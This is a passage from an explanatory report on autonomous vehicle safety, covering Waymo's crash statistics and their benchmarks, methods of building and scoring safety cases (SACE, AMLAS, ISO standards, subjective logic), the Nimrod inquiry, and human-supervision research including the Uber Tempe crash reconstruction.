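Waymo has since published its own comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in five areas, including Atlanta. It reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65 for human drivers, and 7 that injured pedestrians, compared with 93. It also reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

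The next table gives approximate counts calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as known, so they account for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

| Worst outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
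| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance can't plausibly explain any of these reductions. The data are enough to show that Waymo's fleet as a whole has lower rates of all three outcomes than human drivers on the ordinary streets it has served. There is less evidence for individual cities. When CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reported on Atlanta, the cars had driven 5.4 million miles there, enough to show fewer injuries and airbag deployments. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, so an equally safe fleet would have a 30 per cent chance of having none.

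Waymo's records do not yet show whether its vehicles reduce deaths. The company says it has not driven far enough in its operating areas to test this, and it does not report deaths separately. The result also depends on the benchmark, because the national rate counts people killed on every kind of road, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles' involvement in crashes on city streets. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six human-driven vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet that drove that distance would pass the test with one vehicle in a fatal crash but narrowly fail with two.

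Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Each rear-end crash has one striking driver and one struck driver, so human drivers as a group do each equally often. Driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. Crashes involving no other vehicle, and those where one vehicle turns across another's path, also made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In principle this method covers every company, but Waymo accounted for at least 79 per cent of the driverless crashes. The mix of crashes also can't show whether a fleet crashes less often.

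### Which human drivers, on which roads?

Waymo and IIHS disagree about how often human drivers crash in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put the figure at 1.27. The IIHS figure covers a region that includes Oakland and other nearby areas, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo also adds an estimate for unreported crashes. These choices help explain why Waymo claims its cars have 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while IIHS found 35 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds.

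Waymo's benchmark matches the streets it drives on better than the IIHS figure does, but Waymo has an advantage under either comparison. Its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 47 per cent below the IIHS figure, even though its count includes every alleged injury.

Other mismatches could favour Waymo. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, so the human figures probably include much more fast driving. Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day, because the public records of human mileage don't include it.

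Human drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes, but Waymo must report all of its own. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate in its comparison. Without this correction, its 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. It doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons are more conservative.

Teoh and colleagues instead read each company's account of a crash and judged whether an ordinary person would have reported it to the police. The judgement is subjective and depends on the companies' own accounts. Jang found that for 20 of 112 crashes with airbag deployments, the account did not mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues also checked a separate airbag entry in the database to guard against such omissions. Even if they had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 37 per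 cent below the human rate.

Whether an automated car was towed is a poor measure of how severe a crash was, because companies tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Across all operators, Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other party did.

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang calculated that empty vehicles explain about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injures somebody. Waymo's strong counterargument is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries. Having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, although Teoh and colleagues note that extra robotaxi traffic could cancel it.

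Crash rates for human drivers include crashes by people who were drunk, texting or speeding. Streetsblog USA (2026) objected that this makes the average driver far too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a fleet "safe". Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver is more demanding. Waymo answers that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It also says that comparing its cars with the average driver shows what effect they have on the roads today.

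The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo gave a partial answer using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Compared with drivers of recent car models, Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injury. But people who drive newer cars are not necessarily better drivers, so this doesn't show how Waymo compares with careful ones. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's 82 per cent reduction against the average driver would become a 64 per cent reduction against careful drivers. It would disappear only if careful drivers had 82 per cent fewer such crashes than average.

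### Getting more evidence from less driving

Companies can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles before launching a service, so they look for evidence that accumulates faster.

Near misses are far more common than crashes. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood, offers a way to extrapolate from one to the other. For each encounter, the analyst records how close the car came to a collision, for example as the number of seconds left before impact. The analyst then fits a curve to the closest encounters only and extends it to zero seconds. For encounters closer than some threshold, theory suggests a curve of this form, where y is the distance beyond the threshold, σ sets the scale and ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out:

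P(at least y beyond the threshold) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 encounters per million km with less than one second to spare. If encounters become ten times rarer with each 0.2-second reduction in that margin, extrapolating to zero seconds predicts one crash per 100 million km. If they become ten times rarer with each 0.25-second reduction, it predicts one per 10 million km. A small error in estimating how quickly encounters become rarer can therefore change the predicted crash rate tenfold.

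The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the same events as near misses. This assumption is reasonable for late braking in traffic, but it fails when a car never detects a pedestrian, because the car may drive normally until impact, with no near misses beforehand.

A simulator can skip uneventful driving. If another vehicle cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 km, and the car crashes in one out of 1,000 simulated cut-ins, the estimate is one such crash per 10 million km. Engineers can run those 1,000 simulations overnight. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reported that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

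The accuracy of a crash rate estimated from simulation depends on how often each situation actually occurs, how realistically the simulated sensors and road users behave, and whether the engineers have included every situation that matters. If other drivers cut in twice as often as the engineers assumed, the rate of crashes from cut-ins will be twice the estimate. Simulations that reconstruct past human crashes also leave out crashes that only software would cause.

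**Redundant design.** Advocates of BMW's two-out-of-three architecture say it can cut the data needed for validation by a factor of 100 or more. Three separate channels assess the situation and the car follows any two that agree, so a single faulty channel can't cause a crash. If each channel fails in 1 situation out of 10,000, independently of the others, two fail together in about 1 out of 33 million, or 3 × (1/10,000)². Confirming that rate by testing the whole car would take about 100 million situations without a failure, but confirming the rate for one channel takes only 30,000.

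Redundancy reduces the test driving needed only if the channels fail independently. Suppose each channel fails in 1 situation per 10,000, and 1 per cent of those failures come from something that defeats all three channels, such as fog. The car then fails in about 1 situation per million. To show that the shared portion is no more than 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 channel failures, none of them shared, by the same rule of three. Observing that many failures would take 3 million situations, as many as testing the whole car directly. Redundancy therefore reduces the driving only if engineers can establish independence in some other way, for example by giving the channels different kinds of sensor and deliberately testing them in fog.

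### Software updates and new cities

The statistical test assumes one constant crash rate, but companies keep changing the software, so strictly each new version starts with no miles. Waymo pools its releases, arguing that researchers do the same for other safety technologies and that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so fast. It relies on a separate approval process for each release. Pooling fairly measures what the service has done so far, but a bad new version can go unnoticed in a good long-term record.

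The more serious the crashes a bad version causes, the longer the problem would take to detect. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At its usual rate, the fleet has about 11 injury crashes a month. An update that doubled that rate would add another 11, which Waymo should notice within weeks. Doubling the rate of serious crashes would add only about one every five months. To pass the test against the national death rate, a version would need more than 17 months without a death, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

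Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence of safety if engineers can show that the update leaves most of the driving behaviour unchanged. Correcting one map label requires less new evidence than retraining the system that detects pedestrians, although a small change to a complex system can have effects elsewhere.

In a new city, the same software drives on different roads, and early local figures can mislead. The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the result is compatible with anything from 87 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. After 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reported 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

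Insurers often have to price risks with little local data. They use credibility weighting, which combines a short local record with a longer but less relevant one, and gives the local record more weight as it grows. Someone still has to judge how relevant the longer record is. Waymo's 271 million miles come from cities with little or no snow, so they should be given little weight in predicting how its cars would handle a snowy winter.

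## How is a safety case for an autonomous system built and tested?

A regulator can't determine from Waymo's driving records alone whether its cars are ready for a snowy winter. Anyone deciding this must combine the records with hazard analyses, simulations and track tests, and judge how much weight to give each. A safety case sets out that reasoning in writing. Hawkins and colleagues follow the common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

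The argument in a safety case starts with a claim, such as "the shuttle is safe to run in the town centre". Engineers break it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test report, an inspection or a calculation to support. Many draw the result as a tree of boxes in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Wagner and Carlan (2024) note in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that these arguments are usually inductive, meaning the evidence makes the conclusion more likely but doesn't prove it. Two people can therefore accept every test report and still disagree about whether the shuttle is safe.

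### The 4+1 principles

The safety engineers Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly reduced the many standards for safety-related software to four principles, plus one about confidence. The table applies these "4+1" principles to an ordinary braking controller and to software that has learned to detect pedestrians from labelled pictures.

| Principle | Braking controller | Learned pedestrian detector |
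|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety requirements cover the software's contribution to hazards | Engineers list the dangerous commands, such as braking unasked | "Detect pedestrians" is too vague to test |
| 2. Detailed requirements keep the original intent | Engineers trace each requirement down to lines of code | The trace ends at the training pictures, because no line of code describes a child |
| 3. The software meets its requirements | Tests, code reviews and sometimes proofs show this | Tests sample a tiny share of the possible scenes |
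| 4. Engineers find and control dangers that the design introduces | They look for known kinds of programming error | The model may have learned a shortcut, such as expecting people only at crossings |
| +1. Confidence matches the risk | Standards prescribe stricter methods for higher risks | Many of those methods assume that people wrote the code line by line |

Learned software differs most from ordinary software on the first two principles. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) warn that traditional ways of writing safety requirements may not suit learned software. Engineers train a model to recognize pedestrians largely because they can't write down everything that makes a shape a pedestrian.

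Researchers disagree about how much of the traditional approach to safety cases applies to autonomous systems. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that it relies on precise specifications, stable designs and known failures, and so can't transfer directly to modern AI. They are mainly concerned with generative AI, whose abilities developers discover after training, whereas a pedestrian detector has a narrower job. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, think that existing safety processes still work for autonomous systems but need extra methods for perception and decision-making.

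One such method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), guidance from York that Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) present in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*. Developers use it to build a small safety case for one learned component, covering its requirements, data, training and use in the finished machine. For a pedestrian detector, the developer would have to justify the choice of training pictures, including whether they show enough wheelchair users and children in costumes. The final test uses a separate set of pictures that the training team has not seen. The developer then checks that the detector still works with the vehicle's actual cameras.

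### What each standard contributes

Five documents shape most safety cases for automated vehicles.

| Document | Edition | The danger or gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Electronics or software malfunction |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Everything works as designed, but the design isn't good enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | A component that uses AI makes errors that the two standards above don't fully cover |
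| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Separate analyses don't add up to a safe automated vehicle |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The safety case has left something out |

*Safety assurance under uncertainty* (Burton, 2022) divides the malfunctions under ISO 26262 into random hardware errors, such as a failed chip, and systematic errors, such as a programming mistake that every car shares. The standard grades each hazard and requires more rigorous work for higher grades. It also requires a safety case, which compiles the documents that engineers produce during this work.

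ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, such as a camera's inability to see through fog. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. Engineers make the known unsafe scenarios safer and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI, with particular attention to data, training and changes after release. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of the whole vehicle at SAE levels 3 and 4. These two documents have a lower status than full international standards because ISO can publish them with less agreement among its members.

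UL 4600, an American standard, focuses on the safety case. Wagner and Carlan describe its prompts as questions of the form "Have you considered this?" It also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim may be false. For example, a developer that claims its shuttle rarely fails to detect pedestrians could count how often a pedestrian appears suddenly at close range.

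None of the five sets a universal pass mark. ISO 21448 requires acceptance criteria, but Wagner and Carlan note that what counts as unreasonable risk depends on how much risk the organisation is willing to accept.

### Eight stages for one shuttle

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle through a pedestrianised town centre. Its engineers could follow SACE, the York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, which reached version 1.1 in July 2026. SACE assumes they already have a conventional safety process for things like doors, wiring and brakes. Its eight stages cover the parts of the safety argument that autonomy adds or changes most.

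| Stage | What the developer must show | What changes without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The description of the town centre includes everything relevant to safety | Nobody on board fills the gaps in it |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The list of dangerous situations is complete enough | It must include the shuttle's own decisions |
| 3. Safe operating concept | The required behaviour would control those dangers | Written rules replace a driver's judgement |
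| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each part keep the original intent | The semantic gap is often wider |
| 5. Design | The design can meet the requirements | The machine must cope with surprises itself |
| 6. Hazardous failures | The chosen design brings no uncontrolled danger | Errors of perception and judgement count too |
| 7. Operation outside the context | The shuttle notices that it has left its context and stays safe | Most of this argument is new |
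| 8. Verification | Tests and proofs support the requirements | Tests cover a smaller share of what could happen |

In the first stage, which limits all the later ones, the engineers state what the shuttle does by itself and describe where it will operate. SACE calls this description an operational domain model, a broader name for the operational design domain. Listing "people" is too coarse for a pedestrianised street, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. But if the engineers split every category finely, they will have too many combinations to analyse. A bus company can leave such details to its drivers, but anything the engineers leave out of the shuttle's description will probably be missing from its hazard analysis too.

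In the second stage, the engineers compare what is really there, what the shuttle detects, and what it does for each decision it makes. If a child is in its path but it detects a clear path, it will carry on and hit the child. If it detects a child who isn't there, it may brake so hard that a passenger falls. It could also detect the child correctly and still choose the wrong action. Using SACE, the engineers record the first danger as the shuttle keeping its speed along its route with a child in the way. They leave out the detection error because it is only one possible cause.

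The safe operating concept then says how the shuttle must behave, for instance that it must always be able to stop before reaching a person in its path. With invented figures, suppose it travels at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), takes half a second to react and brakes gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, to protect standing passengers. It needs

5 × 0.5 + 5² / (2 × 2.5) = 7.5 metres

to stop. In the fourth stage, this becomes a requirement that the detector must find people at least 7.5 metres away. A detector that manages this for standing children but misses one who is crouching to tie a shoelace might satisfy the wording but not the intent.

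Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle whose long-range sensors fail. It can continue to a safe place in a "reduced operating domain", driving slowly enough to rely on its short-range sensors. If those sensors have a range of only 3 metres, the same formula gives a top speed of about 2.8 metres per second, or 10 km/h.

At the design stage, engineers can add spare sensors of different kinds and a monitor that checks the shuttle's behaviour. In the sixth stage, they look for dangers that come with the chosen equipment. In another shuttle example from the guidance, cameras that judge the distance to the footpath work poorly in strong, low sunlight, so the shuttle may drive too close to pedestrians. Engineers can find such problems with a HAZOP, for which SACE suggests new guide words, including "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible".

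### When the shuttle leaves its context

Suppose the company has approved the shuttle only for light and moderate rain. The shuttle has no rain gauge, so it estimates rainfall from the speed of its automatic windscreen wipers. This works if the wipers reach full speed before the rain reaches the approved limit. The shuttle will then sometimes stop earlier than necessary, but it will seldom stop too late.

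If the rain keeps rising above and falling below the limit, the shuttle could stop and start repeatedly, so the engineers might require several minutes of lighter rain before it sets off again. They must also consider a cloudburst that floods the street before the shuttle can react, leaving it to operate autonomously in conditions in which nobody has shown it to be safe.

SACE calls for a "minimum risk strategy" for such situations. The shuttle might return to its approved conditions, slow down, stop, or hand over to a person if one is available. The right choice depends on where it is, since stopping could block an ambulance. Hawkins and colleagues accept that engineers can analyse only the unapproved conditions they can imagine. This part of the safety case therefore can't be complete, but a cautious general response may also help the shuttle cope with conditions that nobody listed.

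Most of the changes in version 1.1 concern verification. SACE recommends combining mathematical proofs with tests, because a proof holds only for a model of the shuttle and tests can't cover every situation.

SACE's guidance stops when the shuttle enters service, but guidance from SCSWG covers complex systems throughout their lives. SACE also covers only individual machines, so it leaves out problems such as two shuttles that each wait for the other in a narrow street. It takes the meaning of "sufficiently safe" as given, although those words appear in the claim at the top of the argument.

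### What counts as sufficiently safe

The Law Commission asked the British public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. According to Hawkins and colleagues, no option won a majority. Parliament later chose a version of the "competent and careful driver" standard.

Much of British safety law instead requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose an extra sensor would reduce the expected number of deaths over the shuttle's life by 0.001, and the company values preventing a death at £2 million, so the benefit is £2,000. The company should probably fit the sensor if it costs £3,000, but could justify refusing if it costs £50,000. The law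 sets no exact ratio, so cases in between need judgement. British regulators also treat some risks as intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce them.

In 2017 a German government ethics commission proposed that automated driving must cause less harm overall than human driving, a test engineers call a positive risk balance. A service can pass this test while putting some people at greater risk. Suppose that where human bus drivers would injure 10 pedestrians and 40 passengers, the shuttles injure 15 of each. Total injuries fall from 50 to 30, but pedestrians, who never chose to ride, are worse off. Under ALARP, a company could take every reasonable precaution and still run a service more dangerous than the buses it replaced. Using both tests partly addresses each weakness.

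A company can't measure its risk balance until its vehicles have driven far enough. Wagner and Carlan propose a "positive trust balance" instead. Under this approach, a developer may launch based on careful engineering, testing, a good safety culture and a commitment to monitor the results, but must be ready to ground its fleet if a claim in the safety case proves false. Their company, Edge Case Research, helps developers prepare safety cases, so it has an interest in this approach. Launching on this basis is still more candid than claiming a precise crash rate on launch day, although the public bears some risk while the company gathers evidence.

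### 40,000 tests and a 98 per cent target

A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that the decision-maker then asks how confident anyone can be that the claim is true. Assurance uncertainty is the lack of knowledge about whether the safety case's argument is complete and valid. Burton and Herd trace it partly to the complexity of the learned model and partly to that of the task in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*.

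Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, use a method called subjective logic to include this uncertainty in the numbers. Burton also convenes the ISO working group on safety and AI, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *SSS26 Programme*.

To see how this works with invented figures, suppose a perception model must be right at least 98 per cent of the time, and it passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5 per cent. Subjective logic turns r passes and s failures into three numbers that add up to 1:

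belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The model gets a belief of 0.99495, a disbelief of 0.00500 and an uncertainty of 0.00005. By convention, the estimated success rate is belief plus half the uncertainty, which is again 99.5 per cent. With so many tests, sampling error is small, and the lower 95 per cent confidence bound is about 99.4 per cent.

These figures assume that people labelled every picture correctly and that the pictures resemble the streets where the vehicle will drive. If the engineers doubt either assumption, they can treat part of the test evidence as unknown. This lowers the estimate and its lower bound, even though the model's error count is unchanged.

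Suppose, again using an invented figure, that the engineers trust the test evidence only 98.5 per cent. They multiply belief and disbelief by 0.985 and move the rest into uncertainty, which rises to about 0.015. Under the formulas above, about 131 perfectly trustworthy tests would leave the same uncertainty. The estimated success rate falls to about 98.8 per cent and the lower bound to about 96.9 per cent, so the model no longer meets its target.

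Running 400,000 more tests with the same pictures and labels would barely help, because the uncertainty no longer comes from the number of tests. The company would do better to recheck the labels or collect pictures from different streets. If the engineers had put their doubt at 0.75 per cent instead of 1.5, the bound would be just above 98 per cent and the model would pass, but nobody can measure such a doubt that finely. The estimate also depends on counting half of the uncertainty as success, a convention that engineers may change with good reason. The method is therefore more useful for showing which doubts matter than for deciding close cases.

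In a similar example from Fraunhofer IKS's *machine learning metrics as indicator for ai safety*, engineers lower a measured detection rate of 98 per cent to a cautious estimate of 96 per cent, then to about 95 per cent after considering how well the model's confidence scores match its accuracy.

### From one claim to the whole argument

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that GSN has no rule for combining confidence in the many claims of a safety case, and they propose one for each kind of link. If a conclusion needs several independent claims to be true, each added claim lowers confidence in it. With ordinary probabilities, 99 per cent confidence in each of ten claims gives only about 90 per cent confidence in the conclusion. If two independent sources support the same claim, confidence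 in it can grow. Engineers must also state how sure they are that each claim follows from its evidence, a step that safety-case diagrams often don't explain.

These calculations are contentious because critics have found examples where such methods give implausible answers. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York says in *4.3 Provision of sufficient confidence in the required behaviour* that the required level of confidence is a subjective judgement, and lists its practical guidance on this as "To be determined".

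Confidence in the engineering also affects what testing can show. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that showing by testing alone that a design meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take one aircraft about 115,000 years. Regulators approve aircraft much sooner because they already have good reason to think the design contains few or no critical faults.

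Initial confidence has a large effect on the estimated risk, even for a shuttle. Suppose its engineers are 95 per cent confident that it has no dangerous fault, and it then completes 1,000 trips safely. In the worst case, where any fault is just rare enough to have stayed hidden, the chance of failure on the next trip is about 1 in 53,000. If the engineers began with only 50 per cent confidence, that chance would be about 1 in 3,600. High initial confidence is hard to justify in an open environment, because a shuttle can have a dangerous weakness that no inspection of its parts would reveal.

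### Writing down the case against

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, requires engineers to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. They record each one in the case and answer it, change the argument, or openly accept the remaining doubt. Waymo's published approach to its safety case also provides for counter-arguments.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a claim that a system has passed enough tests. A reviewer might ask whether the testers could recognise a wrong result, and whether they restarted the count after every failure, since almost any system would then pass eventually. A system that fails 1 per cent of tests has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 in a row, but a 99 per cent chance of managing it at least once in ten attempts at the full run. The safety case should therefore include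 every attempt.

Subjective logic can represent the partial defeat of a claim, whereas a written doubt either defeats the claim or leaves it standing. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies this logic to a traffic cone detector that had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in earlier tests. A monitor checks the detector's performance in a driving simulator. Confidence in the claim grows while the detector stays within its limits, and each violation moves some belief directly into disbelief.

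Simply adding the new results to the old would often raise confidence after a period with one failure in 100, because that failure rate is lower than the detector's previous one. Herd and Heinemann chose the harsher rule so that the safety case would respond quickly. As a result, its confidence figure works better as an alarm than as an estimate of how often the detector succeeds.

### Nimrod and confirmation bias

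In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared with the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry (2009) concluded that careful work on the safety case would have revealed that fuel could reach a very hot pipe. Those responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork. BAE Systems presented the work as finished with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open.

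Nancy Leveson, the inventor of STPA, uses the Nimrod to argue that people who have to make the case that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wants analysts to start by looking for ways the system could be dangerous. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming the safety case a "risk case" for a similar reason.

Supporters of safety cases reply that the inquiry recommended improving them, not abandoning them. The Nimrod safety case also covered an aircraft that had been in service for decades, whereas engineers using SACE build the argument during development, when they can still change the design. A company that fills in a checklist may be just as biased, and a written argument at least lets an outsider see the reasoning.

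These replies are fair, but they depend on somebody looking hard for faults. A developer that writes its own counter-arguments can choose ones it knows how to answer. An independent reviewer is more likely to raise difficult ones, if they see the underlying evidence and don't depend on the developer for future work.

There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. Serious leaks later became less common, but a new regulator had also taken over and operators had changed their equipment, so safety cases may explain only part of the improvement. Commercial aviation achieved its excellent safety record mainly through detailed standards, without an overall safety case for each aircraft. This shows that safety cases aren't essential everywhere, but airliners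 have trained pilots and much more predictable surroundings than an autonomous shuttle in a shopping street.

No well-known study compares the accident rates of similar systems developed with and without safety cases. An individual case is easier to test because it contains predictions. Wagner and Carlan recommend continually comparing the predicted values of safety indicators with those measured in service. If the shuttle's case predicts one emergency stop per 1,000 trips and the company records five, some claim in it is probably wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

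## What can human supervisors still do?

Safety cases often rely on a person. A developer may claim that a test driver will brake if the software doesn't, or that someone in a control room will free a stuck car. These claims need evidence too, and it is hard to collect because people watch more carefully when they know a test is under way.

### Four supervisory jobs

| Job | What the person can see | How long they have | What they can change |
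|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who monitors continuously | The road, but little of what the software has detected or plans to do | Often a second or two, with no warning | Steering and speed, immediately |
| Driver who takes over on request | At first, only what they were doing instead of driving | Several seconds after an alert | Steering and speed, once they understand the situation |
| Remote assistant | Camera pictures and a question from the car | Seconds or minutes, while the car waits or keeps driving itself | An answer or a suggested path, which the car may reject |
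| Fleet supervisor | Crash reports, maps and the queue of requests for help | Minutes to months | Where, when and how many cars drive, and with which software |

At SAE level 2, drivers must watch the road constantly and step in when needed, while at level 3 they must take over when the system asks. The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe also had to watch constantly, although Uber was developing a car that would eventually need no driver. United Nations rules for level 3 lane-keeping systems normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself. A fleet supervisor can take thousands of cars off the road, but can't intervene quickly enough to keep one from hitting a child who has just run into the road.

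### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle the tasks they couldn't automate. As the automation improves, operators get less practice, but they still have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most investment in operator training.

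Attention also fades during long periods of monitoring. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and to report when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about one double jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. A test driver has more to look at, but may wait days for an event that matters.

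In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do two flying tasks by hand in a simulator while also watching an automatic system that managed the engines. The volunteers caught 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when its reliability stayed constant. When watching the engines was their only task, they caught most failures. In its full report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB reviews this research and concludes that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

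Drivers who are asked to take over from an automated car have an alert to help them. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond. A car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres in that time. Averages from individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, and drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer. These times end when the driver first acts, which may be before the driver understands what is ahead.

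Even a driver who is looking at a hazard may not respond to it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to an obstacle in its lane, and 21 of them crashed into the obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

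Reminders to pay attention help only partly. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. As they learned how the warnings worked, they spent more of the time around each warning looking away or doing other things.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

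On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's SUV was on its second lap of an 11-mile test loop. The operator had completed the loop 73 times with the software driving. The table is based on the NTSB reconstruction.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What the car and the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looks down towards her phone |
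| 5.6 | Vehicle, outside the SUV's path | The SUV continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | The SUV leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see her |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | No change |
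| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | The software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the SUV's path | The software suppresses braking for one second and gives no alert |
| About 1 | Bicycle, fully in the SUV's path | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the SUV's path | An alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gently |
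| 0.02 | Bicycle, fully in the SUV's path | The operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software restarted its prediction each time it gave an object a new label, so it fell back on default assumptions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only after tracking that person steadily as a pedestrian, and it never labelled the woman as one. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road this way.

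Uber guarded against false alarms with a one-second pause in braking, which gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. If the danger remained, the software would brake hard only when that could prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

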